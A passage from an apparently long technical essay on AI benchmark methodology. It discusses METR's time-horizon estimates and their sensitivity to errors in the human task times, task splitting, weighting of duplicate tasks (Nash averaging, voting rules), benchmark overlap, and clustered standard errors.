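Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 0–50% of its attempts at four of the five tasks, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also strong on other optimisation problems, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Whether or not they are, a handful of tasks of one kind added almost five hours to the headline number, which supports the LessWrong objection.

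### Errors in the human times

The method treats each human time as exact, but people take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task with a true length of two hours could be listed in the suite as a six-hour task.

These errors make models that solve the longest tasks look better than they are, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. METR tried to measure the effect in two ways. First, it treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Second, it added extra random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with no errors. This lowered Opus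 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. METR regards the extrapolation as very uncertain and can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. METR leaves out people who failed or gave up, so its time estimates are probably too short for tasks that some professionals can't complete. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

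The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One would expect this if the errors are similar throughout the suite. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if the size of the error depends on task length, which might happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

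### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. They let difficulty vary with human time along a flexible curve rather than a straight line, and used the same curve for every AI model.

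Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those lengths, a small gain in ability can multiply a model's horizon several times. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

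The flexible curve predicted results on held-out families better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The flexible curve put some of those models' horizons outside METR's published intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding matters more for interpreting progress in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026.

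Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on this suite even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But the relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. Difficulty could flatten again somewhere between a day and a month, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect it. METR also found that human time was only weakly related to difficulty on tasks that involve understanding videos.

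### Splitting an eight-hour task into eight

A time horizon takes account of task length, but it may still depend on how an evaluator divides work into tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour project, and an evaluator divides the project into eight one-hour tasks. The percentage of tasks solved will almost certainly rise, but whether the horizon changes depends on how the model fails.

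In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human time. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $h$ as the half-life:

$$P(t)=2^{-t/h} .$$

If $h$ is eight hours, the chance of completing a one-hour task is $2^{-1/8}$, or 91.7%. The chance of completing all eight is $0.917^8$, which is 50% again. In general, dividing a task of length $t$ into $n$ equal parts gives

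$$\left(2^{-t/(nh)}\right)^n=2^{-t/h},$$

so the number of parts makes no difference. An evaluator who sees only the one-hour tasks will find 91.7% of them solved and, from the same formula, work out a half-life of eight hours. The share of tasks solved has jumped from 50% to 92%, but the horizon is the same.

This no longer works if the failure rate changes as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out, and found that the failure rate declines. Such a curve has the form

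$$P(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{k}},$$

where $k=1$ gives Ord's constant rate and a smaller $k$ means that most failures come early. With $h$ at eight hours and an illustrative $k$ of 0.6, the model gets through the first hour 82% of the time. If it is still on track after seven hours, it gets through the eighth 95% of the time.

The effect of the split now depends on the new tasks. If they are as hard as other one-hour tasks, the model solves each of them 82% of the time. The horizon stays at eight hours, but the chance of solving all eight falls from 50% to 20%, because each task has its own risky beginning. If each task instead starts from a correct version of the earlier work and keeps the success rate it had inside the project, the chance of solving all eight stays at 50%. The model then solves 92% of the one-hour tasks on average, which corresponds to a horizon of about 33 hours on this curve.

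METR's logistic curve has the same property. The table compares the three curves for a model with an eight-hour horizon, using 0.6 for both $k$ and $\beta$:

| Curve | Success on an ordinary one-hour task | All eight solved, if each is an ordinary one-hour task | Estimated horizon, if each part keeps the success rate it had in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 92% | 50% | 8 hours |
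| Declining failure rate | 82% | 20% | 33 hours |
| METR's logistic curve | 78% | 13% | 57 hours |

These horizons come from the one-hour tasks alone, with the slope held fixed. In a suite of 228 tasks, splitting one project would have a much smaller effect.

A constant failure rate fits the data poorly. Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but METR's estimate was little more than one hour. Errors in the human times explain some of this gap, because they make the fitted curve flatter, but after METR corrected for them, the 50% horizon was still five or six times the 80% horizon. The Weibull and logistic curves predicted held-out results about equally well, so the data don't show which is better.

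The rate can decline even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. METR records only whether each attempt passed, and the curves compare different tasks, not different moments in one run. A mix of tasks that are easy for a model and tasks that are impossible for it will also make success fall slowly with length. GPT-5's results look more like this, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. Now suppose a model always fails an eight-hour project because it can't do one particular hour of the work. If the project were split into eight one-hour tasks, the model could solve seven of them every time and score 88%, yet never finish the whole project.

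Dividing a long task also changes it. An agent that starts at the fifth hour of a debugging job doesn't know which repairs have already failed unless the evaluator writes this down. A person would have the same difficulty, so if an eight-hour job is split into eight parts and people are timed on each part separately, the times may add up to more than eight hours. A fresh start could help some models, since Sinha and colleagues found that models that answer without reasoning make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier errors.

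The instructions for the eight tasks also contain a plan, because someone has decided what to do and in what order. If a person would spend the first hour working out that plan, the evaluator has done an hour of the model's work. The human times for the new tasks will also be shorter, but that corrects for the help only if planning is as hard for models as the rest of the work. If a model writes good code but plans badly, splitting the task would raise its measured horizon even though the model hasn't improved.

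Finally, splitting the project into eight tasks would increase its total weight. It has a weight of 1 as the only task in its family, but eight tasks in one family would each have a weight of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 together. METR's definition of a task prevents the simplest kind of double counting, because a bundle of independent one-hour jobs never qualifies as an eight-hour task, but it leaves open how finely to divide a long project whose parts depend on each other.

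### Does the suite represent real work?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His two main complaints are that the tasks are artificial and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people.

METR itself listed many of the differences between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score the result, which rules out most work that depends on judgment. The agent doesn't cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks have severe consequences for a mistake. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work.

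An unrepresentative sample of contractors would distort the length of METR's time horizons more than their trend. If the contractors are faster than most programmers, the horizons are too short by an ordinary programmer's standards, and they are too long if the contractors are slower. The doubling time would hardly change in either case, as long as the bias is about the same for short and long tasks. The artificial tasks are a more serious problem. Developers can train models directly on work that a program can check, so progress on it may be faster than progress elsewhere.

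AI companies have begun to publish evidence from their own offices. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses it to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Naam finds that METR-style estimates for the same success rate are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

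Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's contractors are new to each project, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code can be as much as ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. If the full factor of ten applied, a gap of three or four times would remain. Naam's larger numbers come from a rule of thumb that predicts horizons from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not from METR measurements.

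OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks inside the company rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each group is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2¼ hours in October. Both horizons are far below the work week in METR's update, but the increase amounts to a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months.

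Extending the same two curves to 80% success, well outside the data, gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This rough calculation suggests how Naam can find slow progress at 80% while the success rate on long tasks doubles. The agents could do many more long tasks some of the time, but they were not much more reliable on short ones.

Success at OpenAI also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of work researchers hand over. Researchers also decide how to divide their work into requests, and as agents improve they may hand over harder work of the same length, which would hold down the measured success rate. METR avoids this problem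 by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than the ones researchers need done.

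## Duplicate and related tasks in an average

A skill counts for more in an average when a suite tests it more often, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. Extra tasks can change which model ranks first, even when they are exact copies of old ones.

### How a copy changes the winner

Suppose two models take two tasks, each marked out of 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Average with one copy of task 2 |
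|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 73.3 |

A wins the first task by 30 points and loses the second by 20, so it leads on average. The copy makes B's 20-point advantage count twice, which puts B ahead, although neither model has changed. In general, if A wins one task by $d_1$ and loses another by $d_2$, and the suite contains $k$ versions of the second, then

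$$\text{A's lead} = \frac{d_1-k\,d_2}{1+k},$$

and B takes over once $k$ exceeds $d_1/d_2$.

A clone is a task that duplicates, or nearly duplicates, what another task measures. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three models average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to about 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the models' order.

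Grouping the tasks helps only if the groups stay fixed. If the copy of task 2 goes into the same group as the original, the group's mean doesn't change and A keeps its lead. But suppose task 2 is a mathematics dataset, and its designer splits it into algebra, geometry and statistics datasets, each counted as its own group. If each model scores about the same on all three parts, the average over groups becomes about 67.5 for A and 75 for B. An average over questions wouldn't change, because the questions are the same.

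In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found related tasks counted separately in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly. The leaderboard has 20 categories, but they formed only seven clusters when grouped by how 109 models scored on them. For example, simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript are three separate categories that rank models in much the same way. Indices that combine whole benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, are also sensitive to how benchmarks are split.

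### A game between models and tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted an average that copies can't change, so that evaluators could include every available task without pruning the list by hand. Their method, Nash averaging, treats the table of scores as a game between two imaginary players. One picks a model and wants a high score. The other picks a task and wants that score to be low. Both can choose at random, with whatever probabilities suit them. If model $i$ scores $S_{ij}$ on task $j$, and the players pick them with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_j$, the solution of the game is

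$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_{i,j} p_i\,S_{ij}\,q_j .$$

This solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The task player's probabilities $q_j$ are the task weights, so model $i$'s Nash average is $\sum_j q_j S_{ij}$.

In the example with two models, the task player picks task 1 40% of the time. Both models then average 72, and any other weights would raise one model's average above that. Adding a copy of task 2 gives the task player no new options. Each model's average stays the same however the player divides the remaining 60% between the two versions, so the models still tie at 72 under Nash averaging.

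This argument has a gap when a game has several equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues then choose the one with the most even probabilities, and copies can affect that choice. Suppose model A scores 90 on both tasks, B scores 80 and 50, and C scores 50 and 70. The model player always picks A, which scores the same on both tasks, so any task weights are an equilibrium. The most even weights give each task a half, and B beats C by 65 to 60. After someone copies task 2, the most even weights give each of the three tasks a third, and C beats B by 63 to 60. Copying a task can therefore change the order below the leader, though not the leader's score. This could easily happen in practice, because Balduzzi and colleagues rescale each task so that the best score is 1. A model that is best at everything then scores 1 on every task, and Nash averaging reduces to a plain average.

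Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs, although programs had seemed well ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection has too many games that suit programs and too few that test distinctively human skills. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because every agent that the model player uses at the equilibrium has the same Nash average by construction.

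### Judging models on a handful of tasks

The task player chooses tasks to keep scores down, and often needs only a few of them. If B had scored 70 and 65 in the first example, task 2 would be harder for both models. The task player would pick it every time, and B would win 65 to 60 even though A has the higher plain average.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found that Nash averaging can put most or all of the weight on very few tasks in real data. For eight Atari-playing programs, it put all the weight on four of the 54 games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When they added a human player and a program that acts at random, the weight moved to Montezuma's Revenge, Gopher and Asterix, with only Breakout remaining from the first four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, 87% of the weight went to web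 shopping, the one task on which GPT-4 did not come first. With these weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5.

The results also depend on the units of the scores. Scores in the Atari game Skiing are large negative numbers, so with raw scores the task player would always pick Skiing. Evaluators have to put all the games on a common scale first, and the choice of scale affects the outcome.

Nash averaging's main advantage, that it cancels repetition, raises a further objection. Someone who thinks computer security should count double might include two security tasks and one of every other kind. The method is designed to cancel that repetition, so Lanctot and colleagues object that it has no way to express importance. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

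*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. In its game, two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. Each model player gains by outscoring the other, and the task player gains from a large gap between them, so that player favours tasks that separate models over tasks that are merely hard. Games like this can have many unrelated Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute. The paper therefore uses a looser solution, a joint plan that no player would gain by abandoning in advance for one fixed choice. It selects the plan under which such a switch would lower a player's payoff the most, and a model's rating is the expected change in payoff from switching to it.

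Adding copies of a model or task doesn't change these ratings. Under them, four leading models of 2024 tied for first place on LiveBench, a suite of 18 tasks. Each had a different strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was generating code, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was summarising. But repeating an important task still can't give it more weight.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the models from best to worst, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. Evaluators don't need to put the scores on a common scale, and they can give an important task more votes.

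Many voting rules start from head-to-head comparisons. A model that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks is called the Condorcet winner. Several of the nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues compare always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. There may not be one, because model A can beat B on a majority of tasks while B beats C on a majority and C beats A on a majority.

The rule they recommend, maximal lotteries, resolves such cycles with another game. Two players each pick a model, and a player's payoff is the number of tasks that favour their model minus the number that favour the other's. The equilibrium gives each model a probability of winning, which is a third each in a perfectly balanced cycle of three models. It is the only one of the nine rules with all three properties they wanted: it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, it picks the same winner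 for a combined set of tasks when two separate sets agree on that winner, and adding a near-copy of a model doesn't change the result for the others.

That last guarantee covers cloned models but not cloned tasks, because a copied task counts as an extra vote. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example, the first model beats both rivals on two of the three tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner. Adding the near-copy of task 3 ties every head-to-head comparison at two tasks each. Lanctot and colleagues accept this drawback so that evaluators can set the weights.

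Rankings also discard the size of each win, so a one-point lead counts as much as a fifty-point lead. If each vote comes from a single pass-or-fail item, the margin between two models is the number of items that only the first passes minus the number that only the second passes. This equals the difference between their total scores, so majority comparisons give the same order as a plain item average. Voting can change the order only when evaluators combine items into larger tasks or give partial credit.

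In tests by Lanctot and colleagues, all nine rules ranked the same program first among eight on Atari and ranked GPT-4 first on AgentBench.

### Sharing weight according to distance

Exact copies are rare in practice. Nash averaging offers less protection against near-copies, because its weights can jump when the scores change slightly. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, instead let tasks share weight according to how similar they are. An evaluator first places the tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and then draws a ball of radius $r$ around each one. Every location inside the balls has one vote, which it divides equally among all the tasks within distance $r$. A task's weight is its share of the votes:

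$$w(x)=\frac{1}{V}\int_{B_r(x)}\frac{dz}{\text{number of tasks within } r \text{ of } z},$$

where $B_r(x)$ is the ball around task $x$ and $V$ is the total volume that the balls cover. A task far from all others keeps its whole ball to itself, while two close tasks have to share most of theirs.

Take the first example again and place the tasks along a line, with $r=1$. Task 1 is far away from task 2 and its variant, on which both models get the same scores as on the original. The result depends on how far apart the evaluator places task 2 and the variant:

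| Distance between task 2 and its variant | Weight of task 1 | Weight of each version of task 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copy) | 50% | 25% | 75 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 26% | 74.3 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 72 | 72 |
| 2 or more | 33% | 33% | 70 | 73.3 |

A wins if the two versions are less than one radius apart, and B wins if they are further apart. Changing the radius can also change the winner. With $r=0.1$, two tasks 0.2 apart no longer overlap, and B wins.

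Berriaud and Wattenhofer derive the method from a list of requirements. Every task should have some weight, symmetrically placed tasks should have equal weights, and moving a task slightly should change the weights only slightly. Ideally, adding near-copies of a task would also leave the whole cluster with the weight the original task had. They prove that a strict version of this requirement conflicts with giving nearly identical tasks nearly equal weights, so they require only that a new near-copy have almost no effect on the weights of distant tasks. They prove that the method meets the requirements in Euclidean space, but the proof fails for some other ways of measuring distance. Calculating exact weights for large suites takes a lot of computation, but random sampling gives good estimates.

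The method needs a distance between tasks, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the evaluator to choose. They mention that people recognise CoLA and SST-2, two tasks in the GLUE language benchmark, as similar. In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. A distance based on format would put them close together, since both require a single judgment about a sentence, but a distance based on the knowledge they require might put them far apart. The evaluator could also treat two tasks as close if models tend to succeed and fail on them together, but the weights would then depend on which models were tested.

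### How much benchmarks overlap

Researchers measured this kind of overlap on a large scale in 2026. Sha and Zhao's statistic, Effective Dimensionality, estimates how many different ways models vary on a benchmark. It starts from a table of scores with a row for each item and a column for each model. Subtracting each row's mean removes the differences in difficulty between items. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining variation into uncorrelated patterns. One pattern might be that some models do better on nearly everything, and another that some are unusually good at data analysis. If pattern $k$ accounts for a share $\lambda_k$ of the variation,

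$$\text{Effective Dimensionality}=\frac{1}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The result is 1 if a single pattern explains everything, and $K$ if $K$ patterns explain equal shares. Sha and Zhao calculated it for 22 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Rows of scores | Models or agents | Effective Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (complete) | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 |
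| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 |
| GAIA | 3 | 3,098 | 1.2 |

These figures don't count skills. The statistic can't exceed the number of rows or columns, so GAIA, with three rows, could score at most 3. It also depends heavily on the models tested. When Sha and Zhao used 10 models instead of 153, BigCodeBench's figure fell from 29 to 7. Pass-or-fail scores also inflate it. Only about eight of BigCodeBench's patterns were stronger than those in randomly shuffled data, and only the first one or two reappeared when Sha and Zhao split the models into halves.

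Copies also affect the statistic. Two unrelated tasks with equal variation give a value of 2, but ten copies of one and a single copy of the other give only 1.2. A low value can therefore mean that one skill dominates a suite that also tests others.

The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six benchmarks, two of which, BIG-bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, rank its 4,576 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leading model to fourth place, though nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them, and in 12% when the weights stayed closer to equal. First place therefore depends a good deal on the weighting, while membership of the leading group seems more stable.

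A high correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks test the same skill. BIG-bench Hard consists largely of reasoning puzzles and MMLU-Pro of exam questions, but larger models tend to do better on both. Correlations can also change sign with the choice of models. Scores on MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (story-based reasoning puzzles) have a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selection of 188. If developers began to train for exam questions and neglected puzzles, scores on BIG-bench Hard and MMLU-Pro might stop rising together too, and an evaluator who had dropped one of them as redundant would miss the change.

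Topic labels are also a poor guide to overlap. Sha and Zhao measured an Effective Dimensionality of about 18 for 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all use the same software library, almost the same as for 100 tasks from seven libraries. So the Django tasks that make up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified aren't necessarily duplicates of one another.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, measured overlap among benchmarks for agents. They ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, and made three different measurements:

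- They looked for shared patterns in the 16 sets of benchmark scores. A single pattern, roughly general ability, explained most of the variation.
- They selected benchmarks one at a time to cover as many different rankings as possible. After 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one already selected.
- They picked three representative tasks from each benchmark and compared the resulting ranking with the full one. The average correlation was 0.92, but it ranged from 0.99 for WideSearch to 0.75 for CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied.

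Shi and colleagues conclude that the remaining 42 benchmarks add little information. That conclusion is generous, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained. The choice of models also makes the overlap look larger, since they range from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and almost any reasonable test would rank the small ones below the large ones. Tests that agree on that order could still disagree about which of two leading models is better. And with only 16 configurations to rank, three well-chosen tasks can fairly easily reproduce the full order.

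BigCodeBench has the highest Effective Dimensionality of the benchmarks Sha and Zhao studied, but Shi and colleagues list it among those whose scores can largely be predicted from other benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because Effective Dimensionality measures variety among the items inside a benchmark, while Shi and colleagues compared BigCodeBench's overall score with the scores of other benchmarks. Averaging results over its 1,140 varied items can still rank models in much the same order as other benchmarks do.

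Shi and colleagues also built a smaller suite, Harbor-Index, from 82 difficult tasks in 29 of the benchmarks, chosen partly for diversity. It is much cheaper to run than the full collection, but a plain pass rate on it still gives more weight to fields that supply more tasks.

### Weighting by importance

Even a perfect measure of overlap would not determine how much each skill should count, because a skill's importance doesn't depend on how many copies of its task are in the average. In the first example, B should lead if the skill behind task 2 is more than 1.5 times as important as the skill behind task 1.

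Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, approach the question through incentives. In their model, a designer publishes the weights of a benchmark, and an AI laboratory then spends its effort wherever it can raise the score most cheaply. The designer wants the weights to steer that effort towards improvements that benefit society. For a single item, the best weight is

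$$v^*=w\,\frac{x}{x+r\,s},$$

where $w$ is the social value of improving on the item, $x$ is how readily effort improves it, $s$ is the random variation in the result, and $r$ is how strongly the laboratory dislikes risk. If progress is easy and results are reliable, the weight is close to the item's full value. If $x=1$ and $rs=4$, it falls to a fifth of that value, because a noisy item rewards luck and puts the laboratory off investing.

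For many items, $w$ and $v^*$ become lists of numbers, and the formula becomes

$$v^*=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw .$$

The matrix $M$ records how effort improves the items, including effort that improves several at once, and $\Sigma$ records their random variation. This formula also deals with copies. Suppose $n$ items test one skill, respond identically to effort and have independent noise, and the skill as a whole has value $W$. Their combined weight is then

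$$W\,\frac{n\,x}{n\,x+r\,s}.$$

If $x=rs$, one item gets half of $W$, two together get two-thirds, and ten together get 91%. The total rises because more items measure the skill more precisely, but it never exceeds $W$. $W$ stays fixed only if the designer values the skill as a whole. If the designer valued each item separately, adding a copy would double $W$ and the old problem would return.

Haupt and colleagues estimate value, ease of improvement and noise separately for items from a collection of older tests that includes MMLU, but they don't calculate a final set of weights. For value, they use a survey of 1,500 workers, who said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they want to stay involved. A language model matched each test item to kinds of work. For each of the 52 mathematics items in a sample of 317, there was a general-knowledge item that scored at least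 as high on both measures of value and higher on one. That result is easy to get with so many other items to compare against, but mathematics items also scored lower across the whole range.

This result applies to one definition of value. The survey leaves out consumers, students and scientists, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that it also ignores safety and the long-run benefits of innovation. A designer who cared mainly about scientific progress might well give mathematics more weight.

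The other two estimates come from models far smaller than today's leading ones. In models with 4 billion parameters, training on example answers was the way to improve half of the items that took the fewest resources. In models with 410 million parameters, HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty. Larger models might give different figures, but those wouldn't settle whose preferences should determine the value of a skill.

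## How many independent tests a benchmark contains

Related questions also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a reading test has ten questions on each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss most of the questions on it, so the tenth adds much less information than the first. A thousand questions like these can give a score only as precise as a few hundred unrelated ones would, even if every question belongs in the average.

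Benchmark items are related for several reasons:

- Shared passages. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages.
- Translations. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 school maths problems in ten languages.
- Templates. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of each school maths problem by changing details such as names and numbers.
- A shared code base. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects.
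- Repeated attempts. Five attempts at one problem give five results but only one problem.

### The design effect

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the designers had drawn a different set of similar questions. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent questions, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which is 2.8 points here.

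Now suppose the $N$ questions come in groups of $m$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score on one question and $\rho$ the correlation between two questions in the same group, and assume that different groups are unrelated. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$. Each question also has $m-1$ partners in its group, which gives $N(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ turns the total into an average:

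$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 questions in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 182. At 70% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.4 points, and the 95% interval widens from ±2.8 to ±6.7. A correlation of 0.5 is strong. If the model gets one question in a group right, it has an 85% chance of getting another right, compared with 35% if it gets the first one wrong.

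Adding questions to the same groups soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by $\rho$. In this example, ten times as many questions on the same 100 passages would raise it from 182 to only 198, while ten times as many passages would raise it to about 1,820.

### Clustered standard errors

Real groups differ in size, and evaluators seldom know $\rho$ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula from the social sciences that works directly from the scores. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean and $n$ is the number of questions, then

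$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^{2}}, \qquad D_c=\sum_{i \text{ in } c}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s}).$$

The total $D_c$ is how many points the model scored on group $c$ above or below what its overall average would give. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, these totals are large and so is the standard error. If the scores within groups are unrelated, high and low scores mostly cancel inside each group, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

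Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three suites. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective sample sizes in the last column:

| Suite | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
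| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H needs little correction, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. On MGSM, the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Because this is well below 1, each translation adds some information, but the 2,500 questions still provide much less than 2,500 separate problems would.

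### Comparing two models

When two models have answered the same questions, Miller advises evaluators to subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and work with the differences. If the two models' scores have a correlation $r$ across questions, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 3.4 points. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the gap between them is 4.8 points. A paired calculation, which compares the models question by question, lowers it to 3.4 points if the correlation is 0.5. Pairing helps because a hard question tends to lower both models' scores, and this shared effect largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The differences can still be correlated within a passage if one model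 does better on some passages and the other on others, so grouped questions need a clustered standard error for the differences too.

Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points on MGSM. Without pairing or clustering, each model's score has a standard error of 0.9 points and the gap has one of about 1.3 points, so the lead looks statistically significant. With both, the gap's standard error is 1.7 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Dreadnought's 3.1-point lead on a programming test could also be chance, because the test has only 164 questions. Dreadnought is ahead on two of the three tests, but the only clear result is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions.

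Evaluators can use the same reasoning to check in advance whether a suite is large enough. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap. If the questions came in groups of ten, and the score differences within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 5,300 questions.

### Repeated attempts at the same problems

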